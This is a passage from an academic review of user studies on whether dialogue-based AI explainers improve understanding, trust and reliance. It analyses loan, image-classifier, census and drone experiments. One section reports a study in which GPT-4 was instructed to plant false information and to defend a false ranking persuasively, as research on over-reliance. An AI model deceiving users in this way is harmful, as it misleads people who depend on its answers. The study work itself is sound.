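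*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* reviews 48 experiments and other user studies of interactive explanations and describes the evidence for their benefits as unclear. Up to early 2023, most evaluations of dialogue explainers either explored how people used them or asked for users' opinions in a questionnaire.

A study by Sklar and Azhar was an exception. Their participants played a treasure-hunt game with a robot that could explain its decisions in a dialogue. Satisfaction with the explanations was above average, but the explanations did not significantly improve performance in the game. Fewer than a third of the participants felt a need to ask for an explanation, which may be why the explanations made so little difference.

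## Experiments on whether dialogue improves understanding

To find out whether dialogue teaches users anything, researchers need to test users when they can't consult the explainer, which the TalkToModel evaluation did not do. They also need a comparison group that spends about as long on the explanation without any dialogue. Otherwise, any improvement could come from extra time or practice.

### Talking to an expert or reading alone

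*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) describes a Wizard-of-Oz study with 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore. Half of them discussed an explanation by text chat with what they believed was an automatic system, but a machine learning expert wrote the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the same page without the chat.

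The explanations were about image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photo. A feature attribution for a photo marks the regions that counted most towards the label. LIME outlines these regions, while Grad-CAM, another attribution method, colours the whole photo as a heatmap. Each participant worked with only one of the two methods.

Participants looked at the same five photos before and after the session. Three classifiers had given each photo the same label, but the explanations showed that each classifier relied on different parts of the photo. Participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new photos, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. For a photo of a Siamese cat, the right choice was the classifier that used both the head and the body and ignored the background.

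| | LIME: conversation | LIME: reading | Grad-CAM: conversation | Grad-CAM: reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, before | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Right choices, after | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7), before | 4.03 | 4.57 | 4.17 | 4.07 |
| Self-rated understanding, after | 5.30 | 4.60 | 5.43 | 4.40 |
| Trust in the explanation method (1–7), before | 4.15 | 4.37 | 4.40 | 4.22 |
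| Trust in the explanation method, after | 4.92 | 4.36 | 5.19 | 4.42 |

With both methods, conversation improved accuracy by 12 percentage points more than reading did, or a little over half a question out of five. The difference was statistically significant.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding poorly reflected their accuracy. Before the session, people shown LIME explanations did barely better than guessing and people shown Grad-CAM explanations got four out of five right, yet both groups rated their understanding at a little over 4. After a conversation, ratings rose by about 1.3 points in both groups, although the LIME group was still wrong nearly half the time.

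The expert also gave people a lot of new information. Participants asked 397 questions, and only 16 were about how to read the picture they were shown. Another 85 were about basic ideas in machine learning, 95 about what explanation methods are, and 91 about how these methods work. The page had short descriptions of the classifier and the explanation, but it could not cover all of this. Participants might have done just as well with the expert's answers in writing.

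However, the designers would have had to know which answers to put on the page. Several participants thought that a heatmap measured temperature, and one asked how the system could detect heat in a picture, since the animal in it wasn't generating any. Others thought that LIME was the program that classified the photos. Zhang and colleagues admit that they often failed to anticipate participants' questions. Conversation has an advantage here because it reveals misunderstandings that nobody expected. Once the designers know about the temperature mistake, though, a sentence on the page could correct it for most later readers.

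Zhang and colleagues picked photos for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, to find out whether people could use an explanation when it was informative. A participant could therefore do well by choosing whichever explanation looked most plausible. This is a weakness of the test, because that strategy would fail if an accurate classifier had an odd-looking explanation, or if a sensible-looking explanation misdescribed the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether the added trust was misplaced.

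### Replacing the expert with a language model

Two years later, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from the same university, repeated the experiment with an automatic explainer in *Conversational Explanations*. They started from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles both text and images. They had it write practice conversations about explanations, used a second program to remove answers that seemed false, and trained LLaVA-1.5 on the rest. Five rounds of this produced a system called EMCEE. Sixty people then took the same kind of test before and after talking to EMCEE, talking to the original LLaVA-1.5, or reading for 15 minutes. The table averages the results over four explanation methods.

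| | Reading | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, before | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Right choices, after | 47% | 54% | 67% |
| Change in self-rated understanding (1–7) | −0.05 | +0.80 | +1.30 |
| Replies that annotators judged factually correct | – | 72% | 83% |

The groups improved by significantly different amounts, so the benefit does not depend on having a human expert. The figures for each explanation method are much less reliable, because only five people used each combination of method and explainer. With LIME, for example, EMCEE users went from 36% to 52% correct, or four more correct choices out of 25.

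EMCEE users improved even though about one in six of its replies was wrong, judging by a sample of 30. They may have needed only a rough idea of what the highlighted regions meant. LLaVA-1.5 was wrong more than a quarter of the time. Compared with the gains among EMCEE users, its users' ratings of their own understanding rose by over half as much, but their accuracy rose by well under half as much. With only 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that fluent wrong answers raise users' confidence more than their knowledge. Both systems are far weaker than current language models, which would probably make fewer such errors.

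### Choosing questions or receiving all the answers

In a prediction test, people say what the model will predict for a new case. This measures understanding more directly than a choice between classifiers. The correct answer is the model's prediction, even if the model is wrong about the case, so being convinced that the model is good does not by itself improve a user's score.

People can score well without having learned anything, however, because many models behave roughly as common sense suggests. Most people would guess that a model predicts a high income for a 50-year-old specialist with large investment gains. Researchers can allow for this by testing people before and after they see any explanations. Someone who scores seven out of ten before and eight after has improved by only one answer.

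One-shot explanations have a mixed record on such tests. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) summarises work by Hase and Bansal, who tested people before and after several kinds of explanation. Not all of them helped, and combining several methods did not significantly improve understanding. Mindlin and colleagues suspected that people would learn more if they could choose what to look at.

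They trained a random forest on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants classified a set of people by income, using only their own judgement.
2. They worked through altered versions of these people. For each one, they made a guess, saw the model's prediction and its explanations, and then predicted the model's output for a version with a few more changes.
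3. They saw the people from the first stage again, without explanations, and said what the model would predict.

In the second stage, one group clicked on questions from a fixed list, and the answers appeared in a chat window. They could ask which features mattered most or least, what would reverse the prediction, or what would happen if a single feature changed. The other group received a written report with all the answers at once, in the same order. Mindlin and colleagues did not let participants type their own questions, because training a parser like TalkToModel's takes a lot of work and preset questions cannot be misunderstood. The experiment therefore tests the effect of choosing questions and receiving the answers gradually, but not of free conversation.

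The group that chose questions scored higher on the final test than the group that read the report (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the first group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the second about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still strong evidence.

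The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model or in how confident they were. The people who chose questions had learned more without noticing it, so a questionnaire would have missed the benefit. Their predictions were no better during the second stage, and their advantage appeared only at the end, when the explanations were no longer available.

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They removed those who did not finish, failed attention checks or rushed. They also removed anyone who justified a final answer by citing "work life balance", a made-up feature that had no effect on the model. The last criterion may remove inattentive people, but it also removes attentive people who misunderstood the model. If the report led to more or fewer misunderstandings of this kind than the questions did, the exclusions would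 distort the comparison. The remaining groups were almost equal in size, at 53 and 54, but this doesn't show that both lost people for the same reasons.

Among participants who chose which questions to ask, Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 who improved most with 15 who did not improve. Those who improved most typically began by asking which features mattered most, then asked what would happen if particular features changed. Those who did not improve more often started with the what-if questions, and they asked fewer questions overall. Starting with the most important features could help because it shows users which what-if questions are worth asking. But that question was also at the top of the list, so people who began there may simply have been more methodical. Testing whether the order itself helped would require an experiment that assigned people to different orders.

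Both groups rated the what-if answers as the least useful, although the people who learned most used them much more than the others did. Removing the lowest-rated questions would therefore have removed the ones associated with the most learning.

### The pilot with medical data

The success with census data followed an unsuccessful pilot, in which eighty computer science students worked with diabetes data much like those in the TalkToModel evaluation. Some students did not understand the medical terms and looked them up online or guessed. All the features were numbers, and students could not remember the thresholds, partly because these changed from one patient to the next. The test patients were also chosen at random, and often differed so much from the patients in the explanations that students could not apply what they had learned.

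Mindlin and colleagues changed all three things. They switched to census data with familiar features that were mostly categories, such as type of occupation, and tested people on slight variations of the cases they had just studied. These changes are reasonable when comparing two formats, because a test that everyone fails cannot show a difference. But they limit the result to an easy subject and to cases close to the ones explained. A patient's test results, for example, are unfamiliar to most people and hard to remember.

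The pilot also suggests that many people who looked up diabetes figures with TalkToModel would not have remembered them once they stopped using it. For numerical medical data, a dialogue explainer may work better as a reference than as a way to teach people how the model behaves.

### An assistant or a sheet of prepared answers

In the most recent of these comparisons, all participants could get answers to their questions. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people with professional experience of decision-making to predict how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. Participants received a model's prediction, based on features such as temperature, wind and time of day. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature, and all participants could see charts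 of these contributions.

Kruschel and colleagues had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it had learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. People who noticed these patterns could make better predictions than the model. For practice, participants predicted rentals in 16 cases and then saw the true numbers. The model did well on half of the cases and badly on the rest. During practice, one group could question an assistant that used an OpenAI language model and could query the prediction model. The other group could open a panel of prepared answers to questions people had commonly asked in earlier trials.

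Participants then lost access to both forms of help. They made new predictions for money and answered eight questions about how the model behaves and eight about where it goes wrong.

| Measure | Assistant | Prepared answers | Difference (95% interval) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the model | 0.50 | 0.47 | +0.03 (−0.09 to +0.15) | 0.20 by guessing |
| Identification of its errors | 0.34 | 0.31 | +0.03 (−0.07 to +0.13) | 0.17 by guessing |
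| Average prediction error, in bicycles | 100.7 | 97.9 | +2.9 (−10 to +15) | 120.6 for the model |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The intervals show which true differences are reasonably compatible with the data, and they are approximate because they were calculated from rounded averages and test statistics. For understanding, they rule out an advantage for the assistant of two questions in eight, or 25 percentage points. They do not rule out an advantage of one question in eight, which might well be worth having, or a disadvantage of more than half a question. With a sample of this size, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 17 percentage points.

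The small difference that Kruschel and colleagues observed is an estimate from 42 people, and a larger sample could change it considerably. They are therefore too confident when they write that, because the difference was so small, they would not expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially. The interval for understanding includes the 12-point advantage that conversation had over reading in the Wizard-of-Oz study, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

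It is also unclear whether either kind of help had any effect, because no group worked without help. Participants beat the model, but they had also seen its charts and the true number of rentals in 16 cases, and they knew something about cycling in bad weather. Kruschel and colleagues plan to add a group without help in a larger study.

Participants made only modest use of the help they had, which would tend to hide any difference between the two kinds. Klowait, Erofeeva and colleagues (2024) watched people use a chatbot based on GPT-4 to make sense of another AI system, and found that it worked as an explainer only when they actively engaged with it. The novices in the heart-disease study often just thanked the chatbot instead of asking questions it could adapt to.

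### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about dialogue, but they compared it with different things.

| Experiment | Dialogue group | Comparison group | Did the dialogue group learn more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, human expert | A page, plus answers to any question | The same page | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, EMCEE | A page, plus generated answers | The same page | Yes |
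| Mindlin and colleagues | Preset answers, shown when requested | The same answers, all at once | Yes |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Charts, plus generated answers | Charts, plus prepared answers to common questions | No clear difference |

In both image-classifier experiments, the people who read alone had nobody to answer their questions, so the benefit of dialogue could have come entirely from the extra information. The bicycle experiment largely removed this difference by giving the comparison group prepared answers. It also let both groups choose which help to request, since choosing had made the difference in the census experiment. The remaining difference was that only the dialogue group could type a question and get an answer written for it, and 42 people were too few to show whether this helps.

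There is fairly good evidence that people learn more when they can get answers to their questions, and reasonable evidence that they learn more by choosing questions than by reading everything at once. But users who choose questions don't see all the information together. In the comparison by Barbu and colleagues, participants appreciated that a dashboard showed how the model worked in general next to the explanation for one patient. None of these experiments shows that free conversation teaches people more than a good menu of questions.

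### Correcting what people have misread

An accurate answer to a user's question may not correct an earlier misunderstanding. Kacper Sokol, who helped build Glass-Box, and two colleagues studied this problem in *Explanation Navigator*. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants mostly read each explanation correctly, but when it lacked information they needed, they usually did not notice and worked out an answer anyway.

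Seven of the nine assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most for the original prediction. The made-up lender shows why this is wrong. The nearest counterfactual changed only the applicant's years in her job, because a small change there was enough to get her approved. But those years contributed only 1.0 to her original score, while her income contributed 2.0 and her debt took away 1.5.

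The researchers gave participants a dashboard with three kinds of explanation, and then a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Neither reliably corrected the mistakes. One participant read a feature attribution and still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had supplied the right information but never told the participant that the earlier conclusion did not follow.

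The researchers therefore built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and provides another explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves showing how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied. Some had only the explanation and a short note about it, some had the full chatbot, and others had a version that pointed out the explanation's limits without offering another. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, which prevented the low engagement of the bicycle experiment.

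Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants with no chatbot available. The table shows the share of right answers.

| Explanation | No chatbot | Chatbot that only points out limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Single-feature curves | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

For six of the ten questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 60%, more than the average person scored without a chatbot. Choosing that answer more often does not explain the whole improvement, because people with a chatbot also did better on the four questions that feature attributions could answer. They scored 79.2% with the limited chatbot and 80.4% with the full one, compared with 67.6% for people with no chatbot.

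Users of both chatbots spent about 16 minutes on the study on average and could ask whatever they liked. The full chatbot's lead over the limited one (14.5 points with attributions and 22.7 with curves) must therefore come mainly from the content of its replies. The comparison with no chatbot is less informative about dialogue, because participants without one received less information and finished in about ten minutes.

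The test measured whether people knew what they could learn from an explanation, which is useful but different from being able to predict the model's output. The experiment also had no group that read the same corrections without a conversation. In Tešić and Hahn's experiment on salaries, a short written note stopped people from inferring causes from counterfactuals, so correcting some of these mistakes may not require a conversation.

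## Experiments on whether dialogue increases trust and reliance

In the Wizard-of-Oz study of image classifiers by Zhang and colleagues, conversation increased people's trust in the explanation method, but the study did not test whether that trust was warranted. The loan experiment by He and colleagues could test whether people were right to follow the AI's advice. The researchers knew the correct answer for every application, included some that the AI got wrong, and recorded what people thought before they saw its advice.

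### Two decisions on each of ten loans

He and colleagues analysed the decisions of 306 people from Prolific. Each participant read ten applications and decided whether each applicant was creditworthy. After each decision, they saw the AI's prediction, with explanations in some groups, and then kept or changed their answer. They earned £4 for taking part and £0.05 for each correct decision.

The researchers chose the ten applications so that the AI was right on seven. On the other three, it recommended rejecting two good applicants and approving a bad one. In a pilot, 20 people without AI advice got about 60% right.

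Participants were split into five groups of 61 or 62. The first saw only the prediction, the second had the dashboard, and the third had the scripted dialogue explainer with its buttons and menus. The fourth had a version of the script that also asked about the three features each user had named as most important to their first decision. The fifth talked to an agent built on GPT-4, which chose among the same explanation methods, wrote its own answers and let users type freely.

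| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted dialogue | Probing dialogue | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Switches to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RAIR (switches from wrong to right) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR (right answers kept against wrong advice) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
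| Accuracy of final answers | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people agree with the AI more. When they had started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer about a third of the time without explanations and about half the time or slightly more with them. When they had started out right and the AI was wrong, people who saw only the prediction kept their right answer more than half the time, compared with 29% of the time for dashboard users and 11% for users of the agent. The gains and losses largely cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

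The agreement and accuracy figures also show how many wrong recommendations people ended up following. For users of the agent, an average of 8.9 final answers out of ten matched the AI's and 6.3 were right. Both figures can hold only if they followed about 6.1 of the seven right recommendations and 2.8 of the three wrong ones. The same calculation for the other groups gives these approximate averages:

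| Recommendations followed | Prediction only | Dashboard | Scripted dialogue | Probing dialogue | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (out of 7) | 5.3 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Wrong (out of 3) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Even without explanations, people ended up agreeing with 70% of the wrong recommendations, probably in part because the applications the model got wrong were also hard for people. But none of the explanations helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Users of the agent followed 93% of the wrong recommendations and 87% of the right ones.

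### Conversation compared with the dashboard

In their abstract, He and colleagues report that the conversational explainer increased users' understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but their results do not support this. They found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two scripted dialogues in how well people thought they understood the AI. On the objective measure, which compares the features people cite with the SHAP ranking, the only significant difference was that users of the agent did worse than everyone else who had explanations.

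He and colleagues measured trust with three scales from a standard questionnaire. The groups differed significantly on only one, which measures whether people find the system understandable and predictable. People with the dashboard or a scripted dialogue scored higher on it than people with no explanation, but dialogue users did not score significantly higher than dashboard users. The researchers nevertheless count their hypothesis about trust as partly supported, because the average for the dialogues was marginally higher.

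The evidence that conversation affects reliance is also weaker than it first appears. All four groups with explanations had significantly lower RSR than the group without, but only the agent group had significantly lower RSR than the dashboard group. The scripted dialogue group had the highest RAIR, at 0.60, but He and colleagues report it as significantly better only than having no explanation. Even that difference is doubtful, because the overall test for RAIR gave p = 0.026, which misses the threshold of 0.0125 they had set to account for testing four hypotheses.

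The agent's low RSR also calls for some caution, because its 61 users may have differed from the dashboard users in some way other than the explainer they used. He and colleagues randomly assigned people to the other four groups but recruited the agent's users as a follow-up. They had also preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting data, but only for those four groups.

The agent's users gave up the most right answers, even though they tended to trust the AI less on all three scales than the other groups with explanations did. These differences in trust were not significant. Across the whole loan experiment, people who reported more trust kept fewer right answers, but the correlation was weak (−0.20). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes a study by Schaffer and colleagues in which people who thought they knew a subject well reported more trust in an assistant but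 relied on it less.

### People with nothing to count

The AI was wrong on only three loans, so anyone whose first answer was also wrong on all three has no defined RSR.

Schemmer and colleagues' original measure avoids this by pooling all participants' decisions. The averages and standard deviations reported by He and colleagues imply that they scored each person separately, but they do not say how they scored people with no qualifying case. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which uses the same measures for a bird identification task, gives such people a score of 50%. Researchers could also leave them out or give them zero.

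The choice can change the result considerably. If 12 of 61 users have no qualifying case and the other 49 average an RSR of 0.14, the group's RSR is 0.14 when researchers leave the 12 out, 0.11 when they score them as 0, and 0.21 when they score them as 0.5.

Scoring people with no qualifying case as zero wouldn't change the order of the groups' scores much if every group had the same share of such people, but the shares may have differed. Dashboard users and agent users switched equally often after disagreeing with the AI, yet agent users ended up agreeing with the AI more. This suggests that agent users disagreed with it less often initially, perhaps because the conversations about earlier loans had influenced their first answers to later ones. More of them would then have had no qualifying case, and scoring them as zero would exaggerate the fall in RSR.

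People followed an average of 2.1 wrong recommendations with no explanation, about 2.6 with the dashboard and 2.8 with the agent. These counts don't depend on the scoring rule, so the finding that explanations increased over-reliance looks solid. Compared with the dashboard, the agent added roughly one wrong recommendation followed for every four or five users, a smaller effect than the drop in RSR from 0.29 to 0.11 might suggest. Other researchers could settle the scoring question with the data and code that He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) released as *User Interaction Dataset associated with IUI 2025 paper*.

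### A drone study with the same figures

An independent repetition would be valuable, and a study from August 2026 at first looks like one. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 alerts. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another had a dashboard, and a third could question a dialogue explainer running on the language model Llama 3.1.

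The drone study's figures for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR are identical to those for the corresponding groups in the loan experiment. The table gives averages and standard deviations, which measure how much individuals varied. H is a test statistic that is larger when the groups' results differ more.

| Measure | Study | No explanation | Dashboard | Language-model dialogue | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
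| Agreement | Both | 0.74 ± 0.17 | 0.86 ± 0.17 | 0.89 ± 0.11 | 33.66 |
| Switching | Both | 0.31 ± 0.34 | 0.57 ± 0.41 | 0.57 ± 0.41 | 19.14 |
| RAIR | Both | 0.35 ± 0.39 | 0.50 ± 0.44 | 0.48 ± 0.45 | 11.01 |
| RSR | Both | 0.57 ± 0.46 | 0.29 ± 0.44 | 0.11 ± 0.29 | 38.26 |
| Accuracy | Loans | 0.62 ± 0.13 | 0.65 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.10 | 9.09 |
| Accuracy | Drones | 0.62 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.11 | 0.71 ± 0.10 | 9.09 |

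The two studies also report the same H, although He and colleagues calculated it from 306 people in five groups and the drone study had 57 people in three. The p-values differ, as they should when the same H comes from a different number of groups. In the accuracy results, two of the averages differ, but the standard deviations and H are the same.

These figures are not independent support for the loan results. The drone study also reports questionnaire ratings, in which the dialogue explainer scored slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90), understanding (3.78 against 3.68) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). Nguyen and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only, and with about 19 people in each group, differences this small are weak evidence that the dialogue explainer is better.

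### Why people gave up right answers

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth. Users felt they understood the AI, overestimated its abilities, and followed it when they should not have. They think the agent's fluent answers strengthened the illusion.

A direct test would compare how well people think they understand the AI with how well they actually understand it. *Knowing About Knowing* cites a study by Chromik et al. that did this for explanation methods. He et al. measured both but did not report the gap between them. Their main test of self-rated understanding also left out the agent's users, for whom the illusion of understanding should have been strongest. One question asked whether participants could understand why the system gave particular explanations, and a person could truthfully say yes without claiming to understand the model.

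The correlations provide only limited evidence for the illusion of understanding. People who thought the explanations had improved their understanding of the important features tended to keep fewer right answers (a correlation of −0.29), as the theory predicts. But so did people whose chosen features matched the SHAP ranking more closely (−0.30). If false confidence were the main problem, people who understood the model better should have been more able to resist its errors. However, the SHAP comparison partly measures persuasion, and people who have adopted the model's criteria will tend to share its mistakes.

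He and colleagues also point to people's confidence in their decisions, which rose more after the advice among the agent's users than among users of the scripted dialogue. But people can become more confident simply because an adviser agrees with them, whether or not they think they understand the adviser. Average confidence did not differ significantly between the groups.

Time is another possible cause. Across the five groups, RSR fell as the average time spent rose. People who saw only the prediction took 22 minutes and had the highest RSR, while the agent's users took 62 minutes and had the lowest. He and colleagues had told people to expect about half an hour, so many of the agent's users may have been tired or impatient by the later loans. Dialogue users also had to see at least two kinds of explanation for each loan, which would have added to the burden. However, a pattern across five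 averages could be due to chance, and some of the extra time may have gone on waiting for the language model. Comparing faster and slower people within each group would be a better test.

Participants also had little reason to check the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* summarises five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat over-reliance as a choice in which people check the AI when the benefit of a right answer outweighs the effort of checking. They found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and that people engaged with them more often when the reward for good performance was higher. In the loan experiment, catching one of the AI's errors earned a participant five pence. Someone who copied every prediction would have got 70% right, more than any group averaged. Because participants were paid for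 each right answer, agreeing with the AI was a sensible strategy even though it meant accepting all its mistakes.

The reward may explain why people relied on the AI in general, but it was the same for everyone, so it doesn't explain why the agent's users relied on the AI most. Deference to fluent text might explain that difference. The agent's users looked at SHAP explanations significantly more often than users of the scripted dialogues, yet the features they chose matched the SHAP ranking less closely. They apparently accepted the model's conclusions without taking in its reasons. GPT-4 may also have worded some of the results misleadingly, which would lower their scores too.

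The questions people typed suggest how this deference could arise. The 61 users sent the agent 1,946 messages, or about three per loan. Around 40% were the suggested questions. In some of the others, users asked for the agent's opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. A user who asks this is treating the agent as a second adviser. If the agent repeats the explained model's prediction with good-sounding reasons, she may count two opinions in favour of the prediction when there is only one.

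It is unclear which of these causes mattered most, because the agent differed from the scripted dialogue in several ways at once. For a better comparison, researchers could give two groups the same computed answers to the same questions, written fluently for one group and plainly for the other. They could then ask both groups to rate their understanding and to predict the model's output for new applicants.

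### Asking users for their own reasons

He and colleagues had hoped that the probing dialogue would reduce over-reliance. They based it on a proposal by Miller that AI should offer evidence for and against a person's own decision. Suppose a user approves a loan applicant because of her income, her education and the size of the loan. After showing the SHAP chart, the explainer tells the user how those three features ranked in the model's prediction. It then offers to show how one of them affects predictions in general.

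The probing made no significant difference to trust or reliance. RSR was 0.26, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary script, and RAIR was 0.52, compared with 0.60. One likely reason is that the explainer compared the user's reasons with the model's but had no evidence about which were better for the loan in question. A user who learned that the model gave little weight to income could conclude that the model was missing something, or just as easily that she was wrong.

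He and colleagues suggest combining this approach with cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice, for example by committing to an answer first or checking a piece of evidence. According to He and colleagues, experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021 showed that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. However, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, warn that it takes extra mental effort and can lead people to reject good advice.

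The loan experiment already included one kind of cognitive forcing, because everyone had to record an answer before seeing the AI's. This did not prevent over-reliance, since many people abandoned right answers after seeing the AI's advice. It may still have reduced it somewhat, but we can't tell without a comparison group that saw the advice from the start.

In the drone study, Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which operators would have to match the AI's claim to a trend in one of the charts before acting on it, but they did not test it. They would use such obstacles particularly when the model's confidence is low, which would miss many of the most dangerous errors, because a model can be confident and wrong. In the loan experiment, two of the model's three errors were high-confidence predictions, which He and colleagues had included deliberately.

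It also matters what users have to check. A loan officer can use a chart to check whether the model relied mainly on credit history, as the dialogue explainer said. But even if the explanation is accurate, the model's recommendation can be wrong. To judge the recommendation, she needs something else to compare it with, such as her own knowledge of lending or the outcomes of similar loans. A forced check that only confirms the explanation could even increase her trust in a bad recommendation.

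### How people check what a language model tells them

Several studies from 2026 looked at how people use or question language models' answers in ordinary conversations. None of them involved a model being explained, so they are only indirect evidence about dialogue explainers, but they show what people tend to do when they aren't required to check the answers.

Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to give false information and studied how 77 people worked with it. Participants ranked equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice, and counted how many remained in participants' finished work. For the survival task, they compared participants' rankings with and without GPT-4. They also recorded every click, scroll and keystroke, and used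 a program to group similar sequences of actions.

People who adopted fewer errors often read the task carefully before using the language model, and they edited what they copied from it. In the trip-planning task, they pasted text one to three times a minute, while people who adopted more errors pasted five or six times, often whole paragraphs. In the survival task, one participant with low over-reliance asked what conditions on the moon were like and how each item could help, then made her own ranking. Others asked for the ranking and copied it, much as some users of the loan agent asked whether the applicant was creditworthy.

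Asking a further question did not always help. In one pattern, seen in only nine cases, people paused before questioning the language model and then accepted its answer anyway. Liu and colleagues had told it to defend its false ranking with convincing reasons, so it could easily overcome a user's doubts. Similarly, if the language model in a dialogue explainer has misreported a result, asking it to explain further may only produce a better argument for the mistake.

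These patterns are correlations, and they may arise because careful people both read the task first and notice more errors. The researchers also told participants to use the language model, and the time limits made it hard to finish without it. Both conditions probably increased reliance.

Jin, Yoo and colleagues (2026) separate how people ask for help from how they use the answer. For *RelianceScope*, they collected 1,362 chat records from 79 college students who were building a to-do list application with help from a chatbot. They classify each request, and each use of a reply, as passive, active or constructive, which gives nine combinations. A student could ask a thoughtful question and then paste in the answer without reading it. Many evaluations of dialogue explainers count the questions people ask, which would not show how they used the answers.

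*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined a much larger collection of real conversations, with 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message. In about three quarters of the pairs, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that the user could have questioned, and the user's reply was relevant to it. In 28.7% of these, the user checked the answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?", or challenged it by saying it was wrong or proposing a correction. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

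The 71.3% figure does not measure over-reliance, because many of the answers were presumably right, and users may have checked others elsewhere, which the records would not show. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label the replies. One person reviewed 200 examples of each kind of questioning and agreed with 89% of the labels for checking and 92% of those for challenging, but nobody measured how many cases the language model missed.

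Questioning was concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer ones, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. They were more likely to do this when they wanted technical help than help with writing, perhaps because a failed repair quickly shows that the advice was wrong. A loan officer, by contrast, may not learn for years whether an applicant repays.

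The wording of an answer was only weakly related to whether users checked it. When the language model expressed uncertainty, the odds that a user would check the answer instead of accepting it were about 10% higher. Adding "this may be wrong" to a dialogue explainer's replies may therefore do little by itself to make users check them, although an observational study cannot establish the effect of adding it.

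Users also had little to inspect. Nearly a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. Dialogue explainers can give users more to inspect, such as the computed result and a way to run the explained model on a changed application.

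## Experiments on whether text persuades more than pictures, or than no explanation

The loan experiment could not separate the effect of the agent's fluent wording from that of free conversation. The experiments below all use one-shot text, so they test how persuasive it is without dialogue.

Before language models were common, explanations of image classifiers were usually pictures. In 2020, Chu, Roy and Andreas ran a trial in which people estimated the ages of faces with help from a model. Visual explanations changed neither people's accuracy nor their trust in the model. A useful comparison of text and pictures therefore also needs a group that gets no explanation, to show whether the pictures had any effect.

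### Chest X-rays with text, a heatmap or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included such a condition. The study recruited 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion came with no explanation, a heatmap, a written explanation, or both a heatmap and a written explanation. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of these four conditions.

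The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every condition. The same image classifier made all of them, though participants thought they were using four different AI systems. Participants had more reason to check the advice than the loan participants did, because the top fifth earned double pay.

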